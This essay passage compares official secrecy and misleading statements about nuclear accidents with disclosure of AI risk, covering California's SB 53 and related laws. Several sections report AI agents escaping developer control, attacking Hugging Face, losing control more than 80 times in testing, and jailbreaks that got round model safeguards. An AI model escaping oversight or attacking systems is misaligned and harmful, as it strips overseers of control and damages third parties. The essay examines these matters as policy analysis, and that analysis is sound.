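The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a class of secrets called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Most government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, so people came to call it "born secret". On a literal reading, even a physicist who worked out a better bomb privately couldn't legally share her design.

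The government relied on this idea in 1979, when it asked a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from published sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The higher courts therefore never decided whether the government can stop people from publishing a secret they worked out themselves.

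Keeping a bomb's design secret passes Kant's publicity test, and so does openly withholding dangerous details of an AI model. But the 1946 definition was so broad that officials could also use it to hide facts that citizens needed, such as how many bombs there were and what they would do to a city.

### Oppenheimer and Operation Candor

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, objected to this secrecy in his July 1953 essay *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*. He compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other, but only at the risk of its own life. He asked officials to be candid with the public about the arms race, and said he couldn't give the most important figures because they were secret.

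Oppenheimer's best argument was that secrecy leads to bad decisions. A senior air defence officer had told him that the country's policy was to protect its bombers, and not really the country itself. He thought such follies could survive only when the people who knew the facts had nobody to discuss them with. In his words, the facts had become "too secret for discussion, and thus for thought".

President Eisenhower's staff were already planning a series of broadcasts about the nuclear danger, called Operation Candor. The drafts described so much destruction that people in the White House called them the "Bang! Bang!" papers, and Eisenhower didn't want to terrify the country without offering it any hope. The plan was eventually reduced to one speech, "Atoms for Peace", which he gave in December 1953. He disclosed a few facts, including that the latest atomic bombs were more than 25 times as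 powerful as the first ones. He also proposed an international agency for peaceful uses of nuclear material. That same December, the government suspended Oppenheimer's access to secrets.

Eisenhower's worry was reasonable, since people who feel helpless may stop listening. But he could have offered hope without leaving out so many of the frightening facts. Most Americans still knew little about radioactive fallout when a test went wrong less than three months later.

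### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons, equal to six million tons of TNT, and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert, but it produced extra fuel for the explosion. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) compares the blast to 1,000 Hiroshimas. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours and forced emergency evacuations. According to an official history from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bravo was the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians.

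White ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness.

On 11 March, before the boat reached port, the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it had moved 28 Americans and 236 islanders as a precaution during a "routine" test. It admitted that they had unexpectedly received some radiation, but said they had no burns and were well. The claim about burns may have been true that day, because radiation burns can take two weeks to appear, though many people from Rongelap, the worst-affected inhabited atoll, soon had them. But nobody who knew the bomb had been two and a half times as powerful as planned could honestly have called the test routine.

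Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, gave a fuller account on 31 March. In *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954), he released the parts of his report to Eisenhower that would not compromise "information vital to our national security". He conceded that the yield had been about double the estimate. But he said that the islanders had seemed well and happy to him, that the *Lucky Dragon* must have been well inside the danger zone, and that the crew's skin damage probably came from chemicals in the coral ash rather than radioactivity.

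Strauss was wrong about the boat and the burns, but he may have believed what he said, perhaps because it suited him. He privately told Eisenhower's press secretary that the *Lucky Dragon* was a Soviet spy ship, so he was even more suspicious of the crew than he admitted in public.

Castle Bravo also shows how hiding a weapon's design can mean hiding its danger. Japanese doctors wanted to know what was in the ash so that they could treat the crew. American officials wouldn't tell them, because the mixture of radioactive elements could reveal how the bomb worked. This didn't protect the secret. Japanese scientists analysed the ash themselves, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat used their results to work out that the bomb got much of its energy, and most of its fallout, from splitting ordinary uranium packed around the hydrogen fuel.

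The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from his blood transfusions.

Americans got no official description of the fallout until February 1955, in a commission report that Strauss (1955) introduced. It showed that Bravo had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles. Until then, civil defence officials planned city evacuations without being able to warn people that fallout might reach them in the countryside. The secrecy didn't protect the testing programme either, since the accident caused worldwide outrage and pressure for a ban on nuclear tests. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 after officials told them it was safe, but left again in 1985 because they no longer believed it.

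### The Windscale fire

On 10 October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. It burned for 16 hours and released so much radioactive iodine that the authorities banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometres. A committee led by Sir William Penney, a senior nuclear scientist, reported on the causes about two weeks later. The government kept the committee's report secret until 1988, according to Davies (2017), in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*.

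The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons on 8 November that he was anxious to give it "the fullest possible information". Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, shows that he offered members a White Paper containing "a less technical version" of Penney's report. But Macmillan had told his cabinet that publishing the original would not be in the public interest. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* describes papers showing that he ordered a rewrite of the report and that officials tried to recover every copy of the original.

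A member who heard "less technical" would have assumed that only technical details were missing. Richard Wakeford, who edited the journal that printed the full report in 2017, says Macmillan suppressed it because it clearly identified the failings behind the accident. Macmillan feared that revealing them would spoil talks with the United States about sharing nuclear information again. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, an American law meant to keep bomb designs secret, had ended such sharing even with Britain, America's wartime partner. The law therefore gave Macmillan a reason to hide the failings from British voters. The two countries resumed nuclear co-operation in 1958.

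Another possible motive was to protect public confidence in the nuclear industry. According to Learning on Screen's radio broadcast *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), officials had warned Macmillan that the inquiry's report would damage it. This would explain why the British gave information from the inquiry to a team of American nuclear officials but not to the public. Robin Cook, an opposition politician, complained about this when the papers came out.

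Macmillan disclosed some of the failings behind the fire. He told the Commons that there were "deficiencies in organisation" at the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, and that he had asked Sir Alexander Fleck to recommend remedies. A minister pointed out in Hansard (1988) that scientists at the Authority had mentioned the release of polonium, a dangerous radioactive element, in two papers in 1958. The minister also claimed that everything in the newly released documents about the fire's causes and effects was already public. Macmillan seems to have hidden more about who had failed, and how badly, than about what the fire released. The Soviet government hid much more. When a nuclear waste tank exploded in the Urals, within two weeks of the Windscale fire, it evacuated 10,000 people but didn't officially acknowledge the accident until 1989.

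Four weeks after the fire, Macmillan also reassured the Commons that there was "no evidence" of significant harm to any person, animal or property, but cancers caused by radiation take years to appear. Ministers were still saying in Hansard (1983) that there was no evidence the fire had given any member of the public cancer. The Irish Times' *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster* reports a later estimate of up to 240 extra cancer deaths. Nobody could confirm it, because cancer kills more than 150,000 people in Britain every year. *Mortality and cancer registration experience* (2010) followed workers involved in the fire for 50 years and found no measurable effect on their health, but there were too few workers to detect a small effect. Macmillan could therefore have said "no evidence" truthfully whether the fire was going to kill nobody or 240 people.

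Suppressing Penney's report probably added few deaths, because the milk ban was public. It mainly protected the people responsible for a dangerous reactor from criticism, and for thirty years it denied voters a fair chance to judge them.

### The missiles in Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest example of a government lie that helped to avert a catastrophe. In October 1962 the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy demanded their removal. Officially, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew them in return for an American promise not to invade the island. But on the evening of 27 October, Kennedy had sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey if the Soviets kept this part of the deal secret.

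The next day Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy that he understood the "delicacy" of discussing the matter openly, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Within hours of Khrushchev's public announcement, Kennedy telephoned former presidents to mislead them. He told Eisenhower that the Soviets had proposed a trade involving Turkey, but "we couldn't get into that deal", as the History News Network recounts. In February 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who knew about the promise, told Congress that there had been no deal, which, like Kennedy's claim, was a lie by the traditional definition.

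Kennedy had serious reasons for secrecy. Turkey was an ally and wanted the missiles, so an open trade would have suggested that Washington would bargain away its allies' protection when threatened. Political opponents would have accused him of giving in to blackmail just before congressional elections. Each day of the crisis also brought another chance of accidental war.

But the lie may have been less necessary than it looks. In 1987 Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, revealed that Kennedy had prepared a fallback. If the private offer failed, an intermediary would ask the UN secretary-general to propose the trade publicly, so that Kennedy could accept it. We can't be sure he would have gone through with this, but he at least considered an open trade. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found in Soviet records that Khrushchev had decided to retreat before he heard about Robert Kennedy's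 offer (*One Hell of a Gamble*, 1997). The promise may have made his decision easier to carry out, but it probably didn't cause it.

The deal also stayed secret long after the danger had passed. Nine American officials knew about it, and the Wilson Center says the survivors did not fully acknowledge its official status until 1989. If each had a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all nine would keep it was about 63%, compared with 36% for a group of twenty. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy's former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen made the first authoritative American admission of an explicit deal at a conference in Moscow in January 1989, after prodding from Dobrynin. Sorensen had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. Until then, Rusk and the former national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had insisted that Robert Kennedy gave only an informal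 assurance.

The American missiles had left Turkey by the end of April 1963. The State Department had told its embassies to avoid any comparison with the withdrawal from Cuba, but not to block every photograph, since that would make the dismantling look too mysterious. In 2013 the Defense Department was still deleting references to Turkey from documents about the crisis.

The lie damaged the reputation of Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, who had advised Kennedy to consider the missile trade that Kennedy later made in secret. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) calls him Kennedy's most consequential, though unacknowledged, adviser in the crisis. That December, two journalists close to Kennedy published an article in which an unnamed official accused Stevenson of having wanted "a Munich", after the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part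 of Czechoslovakia. Readers came to despise Stevenson for suggesting the trade.

Americans also wrongly thought Kennedy had won the crisis by refusing to give way, when he had combined threats with a concession. Bundy admitted in 1988 that the secrecy had misled colleagues, successors and allies into thinking that standing firm had been enough. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson was not one of the nine who knew about the deal. A year later he was president, and he soon had to decide whether to fight or compromise in Vietnam, with advice from people who had hidden the deal from him. Nobody can show that he would have decided differently if he had known about it.

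### Why leaders deceive their own people

Khrushchev knew the truth about the missiles in Turkey, but the American public didn't. This fits the main finding of *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, that leaders lie to each other less often than one might expect and probably lie more to their own people. Governments distrust their rivals and check what they say, so lies between them seldom work. Citizens are more inclined to trust their own leaders and have fewer ways to check their claims.

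Mearsheimer describes several kinds of lies that leaders tell because they think lying serves the country. In what he calls fearmongering, a leader who sees a threat exaggerates it because he doubts that the public will otherwise recognize it or make the necessary sacrifices. A researcher who exaggerates AI risk for the same reason tells the same kind of lie, but without a government's authority. In a strategic cover-up, a leader hides a failure, or a policy that he thinks is wise but unpopular. Mearsheimer counts Kennedy's denials as a cover-up of an unpopular policy, and thinks they served the country well.

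He also expects leaders to fearmonger more in democracies, because democratic leaders depend more on public opinion. He thinks such lies are dangerous, since a leader who has to deceive the public to win support for a policy may have a bad policy. His examples include the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq. In October 2002 Congress received a secret intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons that included objections from some agencies. The public version left out much of this disagreement. Senator Bob Graham had read the secret version and voted against the war, but he couldn't legally tell voters everything that had persuaded him.

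The same thing can happen in closed briefings about AI. A legislator may come out convinced that a model could help terrorists, or that it couldn't, and her constituents have to trust her without knowing what convinced her. If the officials left something out, outside experts can't correct the omission because they don't know what the officials told her.

### What governments have withheld about AI

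The clearest reported case of the US government keeping an AI danger from the public involves a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In autumn 2024, outside researchers took part in a red-teaming exercise, attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. WIRED reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave and had documented them in a report that NIST never published. In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant dated this to January 2025 and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions".

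Several people told WIRED that NIST had held the report back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* quotes a former NIST employee who said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and who compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and its parent department declined to comment. If these accounts are right, officials withheld the report without needing an order, because they guessed that the next administration would dislike it. In July the new administration published a plan that called for this kind of testing.

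The comparison with tobacco goes too far, because there is no sign that NIST told anyone the systems were safe. But NIST could have removed any instructions that might help attackers and published the rest. Withholding the whole report left companies and customers unaware of weaknesses they might have fixed or avoided.

In June 2026 the US government instead claimed a danger without showing the evidence. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration, and said that the technique found only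 minor flaws that other public models could also find. It complained that the government had offered only "verbal evidence", according to Business Today's *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access*.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (IBTimes UK, *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*), but he didn't say what had been wrong with it. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says the controls were never explained. Press reports suggest there was a real concern. The Financial Times, cited in *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, reported that Amazon and other companies had warned of jailbreaks, and that Anthropic had promised to look for such problems and fix them.

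Most of what we know about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales and had a strong incentive to call the danger small. The government may have had better evidence than it shared. It could reasonably keep a working jailbreak from the public, as it would a bomb design. But it had much less reason to keep details from the company that had to repair the model. It could also have told the public what kind of harm it feared and how serious it thought that harm was.

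Governments also receive secrets from companies. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency agency summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. A company may write more frankly if it knows competitors and journalists won't read them, but citizens can't compare the summaries with what the company says in public.

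### Agreements with China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it would meet by November. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

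Such a channel has to be partly confidential. Neither government would report a dangerous failure if the other might use the report to embarrass it publicly, or if the report revealed how to repeat the failure. But Robin Cook's complaint about Windscale would also apply if American officials told Beijing that an AI system had escaped its developers' control and didn't tell Americans, because they would be trusting a rival with a warning they withheld from the people in danger.

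After the summit Bessent announced another agreement, on military uses of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement. Bessent's descriptions of it differ. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The second, narrower version might allow an AI system to choose and attack a single target on its own. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell which version the leaders accepted, or whether they understood it in the same way.

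This differs from the 1962 deal because Bessent announced the agreement and there is no evidence that he was hiding a concession. But an American president could get China to limit its AI development by secretly offering something in return, such as access to better chips, and then tell voters that China had backed down under pressure. Later presidents might then try pressure alone, as Americans who misunderstood the missile crisis were inclined to do. China's promise would also be harder to check than the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey, which the Soviets could verify, because a country can train an AI model inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

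### Who can check?

At the summit in Shenzhen, President Trump called AI "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements and needed watching. He opposes strict rules, which gives him a motive to play down the danger, but he may well believe what he says. In Macmillan's case, people could compare the public account with the private one only after thirty years, when Britain released his remarks to his cabinet, but people making AI policy would need a correction much sooner.

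In the 1957 debate Harold Davies, a member of Parliament, asked Macmillan for a completely independent committee that could investigate nuclear accidents and give the public the facts. Such a committee could have checked officials sooner. Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked, in one way or another, under the Atomic Energy Authority. He did publish comments from a special committee of the Medical Research Council on the measures taken to protect people's health. But Penney's own committee had prepared the "less technical version" of its report, so no outsider told readers whether that version left out anything important.

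A government that wanted people to believe a claim about AI based on secret evidence could show all the evidence to experts who didn't work for it or for the company concerned. The experts would keep any dangerous methods secret, but would be free to say in public whether the official summary was fair. They should be able to contradict officials who exaggerate a danger as well as those who play it down. Finding such experts is difficult, since many of the people who understand the most powerful models work, or hope to work, for the companies that build them. Foreign testers can help, as Britain's AI Security Institute did by testing Mythos, though they depend on the companies for access.

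Outside experts also can't find evidence that the government never collected. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China has broad power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies and has no central body for testing. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's has nearly $90 million. If the American agency had spent its whole budget testing the 59 notable models that American developers released in 2025, it would have had about $250,000 for each. When a government requires few reports and does little testing, its officials can truthfully say that they know of no serious danger, even if one exists.

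## What does the law say about misleading statements on AI risk?

American law leaves most people free to exaggerate or play down the risk of an AI catastrophe. But California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars the companies that build the most powerful models from making false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of those models. The state has since sued OpenAI over its safety assurances, but under older laws.

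### What SB 53 forbids

The act, as given in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year counts as large and has extra duties.

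A catastrophic risk, under the act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
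- escape the control of its developer or user.

This definition includes disasters far smaller than human extinction but leaves out some very large ones. For example, if AI systems gradually took over a country's economy and government, there might be no single incident the law could apply to.

A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Because the ban covers misleading statements, a company can break it by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, it might truthfully announce that outside experts tried for a month and failed to get its model to design a virus, but omit that its own staff later succeeded.

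SB 53's ban on misleading statements doesn't apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely calls a model safe without testing it isn't lying under the traditional definition, but his company may still have broken the law, because the statement was unreasonable. A court could therefore fine a company for some careless errors as well as for deceit.

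California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. That maximum is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so smaller ones are subject to the ban but not to the fine.

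Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which gives investigators a chance to check the stated reason.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or breaking the act, they can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The company may not punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it. But these protections don't cover contractors, or employees who go to a newspaper. SB 53 alone wouldn't stop a company from asking departing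 staff never to criticise it in public, as OpenAI did until 2024, provided they could still report to the authorities.

### Reassurance, exaggeration and silence

Suppose a large developer finds in tests that its new model gives expert-level help in making a virus more infectious, and then announces that the model poses no catastrophic risk. The announcement breaks the ban unless the developer reasonably believed it was true, for example because it had since added safeguards that blocked every such request.

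Now suppose the tests found nothing alarming, but the company wants to look powerful, so it says at the launch that its model could help an amateur start a pandemic. That statement breaks the ban too, because the ban isn't limited to reassuring statements. But the company could easily avoid the ban by talking about AI in general. If its chief executive says, without believing it, that "AI" may kill everyone within ten years, he is probably not making a statement about the company's own frontier models.

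The ban covers only statements, so a company doesn't break it by saying nothing. But when a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish, by the release date, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A summary that left out the result about the virus would itself be misleading. For a model that it keeps for its own use, the developer only has to send the state a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months.

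SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most incidents count only if they cause harm, such as death, injury or a catastrophe as the act defines it. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face. A company whose agents did something similar could argue that it had no duty to report the attack, but whether it was right would depend on whether the agents had deceived it in this way.

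### The complaints against OpenAI

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law over a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

In September the same group, a nonprofit called the Midas Project, alleged at least three violations by OpenAI. In May, OpenAI had published a framework in which it promised to rate each new model's risk from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI published no such ratings for its next three major releases. Anyone who had read the framework could see that they were missing. OpenAI did assess the models under an older framework, but the Midas Project says the older one has no category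 for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

California's case against OpenAI is about deception. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped.

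If managers saw those signs and kept praising their oversight, they deceived the public, but if they missed the signs, they may have sincerely believed in safeguards that didn't work. Bonta may not have to prove which happened, because under California's Unfair Competition Law a business practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the business intended.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

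OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on its models' behaviour and would keep working with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on any of this when the suit was reported.

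Bonta's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus profits from the alleged misconduct, rather than SB 53's fines of up to $1 million. One advantage of using the older laws is that he doesn't need to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned an incident that could kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.

Other states have sued OpenAI over more familiar dangers. In June, Florida accused the company and Sam Altman of hiding ChatGPT's risks to its users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation.

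### Does the ban teach companies to keep quiet?

Critics of SB 53's ban on misleading statements object that it gives companies a reason to stop talking about catastrophic risk at all, since an executive who avoids the subject in interviews can't say anything false about it. The good-faith exception should protect honest executives, but their lawyers would rather they never had to rely on it. The public might then lose honest warnings as well as false reassurances.

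Bonta's lawsuit gives this objection some support, although he didn't bring it under SB 53. He notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps him argue that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. He would have had less evidence against a company that had never warned anyone.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish assessments of the catastrophic risks of each frontier model they release, so they can't avoid the subject entirely. But they don't have to discuss these risks on podcasts, predict what their future models will do or reveal what their executives privately fear. Companies had reasons to avoid these subjects even before SB 53, such as not wanting to worry investors.

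So far, the law hasn't stopped AI companies from speaking publicly about risk. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the risk of extinction, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack all came after it took effect. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). We can't tell what else these companies would have said without the ban.

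SB 53 may do more to discourage specific promises. A large developer must publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, but it decides how strict the framework is. If it promises to rate four kinds of risk and rates only three, the state can fine it. If it promises only to "consider relevant risks," a violation is much harder to prove.

### Misleading regulators and investors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and will risk penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

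Companies face much larger fines under the European Union's AI Act, but for misleading regulators, not the public. A company that gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A company can break this rule by leaving something out, since incomplete answers count. The rule doesn't cover an executive who tells the regulator everything but falsely reassures a television audience.

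The main anti-fraud rule in American securities law, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact and half-truths in connection with buying or selling shares. An investor who sues must show that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements.

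A warning can also be a half-truth. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook over its warning that someone might misuse its users' data. The investors alleged that Facebook knew this had already happened. An AI company would run a similar risk if it told investors that its agents "could" escape after they had already done so many times.

Most estimates of AI risk are opinions, but a court can treat an opinion as false. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, that a speaker misstates an opinion if she doesn't hold it. She may also mislead investors by leaving out facts about how she formed it. A chief executive who privately put the risk of catastrophe at 10% could therefore be liable for calling it "negligible, in our view" in a prospectus, if a court thought the difference mattered to investors.

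Regulators can also act against companies that exaggerate what their technology can do. In 2024 two investment advisers paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. A company that overstated a model's dangers to make it look powerful might mislead investors in the same way.

### Who may still mislead the public

No general American law forbids people to mislead the public about a danger. A researcher who tells a legislator that the risk is 50% when she believes it is 10% breaks none of the laws above, as long as she isn't speaking for a company they cover or selling shares. The same is true of a campaigner who makes that claim on television. But a researcher who lied under oath could commit perjury, and a campaign group could face a fraud suit for deceiving donors about how it would use their money.

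Governments are largely free to mislead the public about AI risk as well. SB 53 regulates developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If an official tells voters that AI is safer than he believes, he answers mainly to those voters and their representatives.

The Constitution's protection of free speech would make a broader law difficult to defend. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned a California water board member who had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor. Congress had made such lies a crime, but six of the nine Supreme Court justices found the law unconstitutional. Four said that a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false, and that people could answer the lie with the truth. The other two would have accepted a narrower law. They worried that the threat of prosecution would discourage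 people from saying true things, and that officials would use it against people they disliked. The justices accepted that governments can still punish fraud and perjury.

These worries apply strongly to AI risk. Experts' estimates differ so widely that a prosecutor couldn't prove exaggeration by showing a court the correct figure, and would instead have to prove what the speaker privately believed. A government that wanted less alarm could investigate frightened campaigners and ignore the reassuring ones, or do the opposite if it wanted more.

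Rebutting lies also works better against campaigners than against companies. When campaigners overstated the AI Impacts survey's findings, critics could look up the results and correct the claims. Outsiders can't correct a company's account of an unpublished test, which is a good reason for stricter rules on what companies say about their own models.

Courts give no constitutional protection to false or misleading commercial speech, but they may disagree about whether a company's remarks on AI safety are commercial. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court treated Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, so a customer could sue over it under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate, and OpenAI could argue the same about its safety assurances. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's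 appeal but dismissed it without settling the question.

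## Can a speaker simplify or keep silent without deceiving?

American law allows the researcher to tell the legislator "fifty per cent", so obeying it won't help her avoid misleading him. She also can't tell him everything she knows about AI in the minute he gives her. Leaving things out isn't always deceptive, and some facts may be too dangerous to mention.

### Truths that are dangerous to spread

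*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. Just knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible, for example, helps people who are trying to build one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Attackers can choose among many ways of doing harm, and experts who keep discussing a country's weakness against viruses show them which one could work. A researcher who describes on television exactly how AI could help a terrorist may therefore add to the danger, even if viewers could find every fact in a library.

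This definition is broad enough to abuse. If voters might respond to an honest estimate of AI risk by demanding that their country build AI faster, an official could call the estimate an information hazard and hide it. But the estimate only gives voters a reason to choose a policy the official dislikes, whereas a recipe for a virus gives someone the means to kill. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He adds that the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, or to say more when the danger comes from people knowing only part of the truth. He also describes a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions will destroy the fragile habit of reporting truthfully.

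When a speaker must withhold something, she can say so, as the US government did with its bomb designs. The legislator then knows there is a gap and can ask someone else to look into it. If she doesn't tell him, he may assume her answer is complete.

Refusing to comment can reveal the secret. Suppose a tester examines 100 AI models and finds that ten could help someone make a weapon. If she says "no comment" only about those ten, everyone knows which they are. If she also refuses to discuss 30 harmless ones, each model she won't discuss still has a 25% chance (10 in 40) of being dangerous. To reveal nothing, she must refuse to discuss all 100, and then she can't reassure anyone about the 90 harmless ones. But the public needs to know which models are dangerous, and she only has to hide how to misuse them. She can publish her verdict on every model and announce in advance that she will never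 describe the methods.

### The bird flu papers

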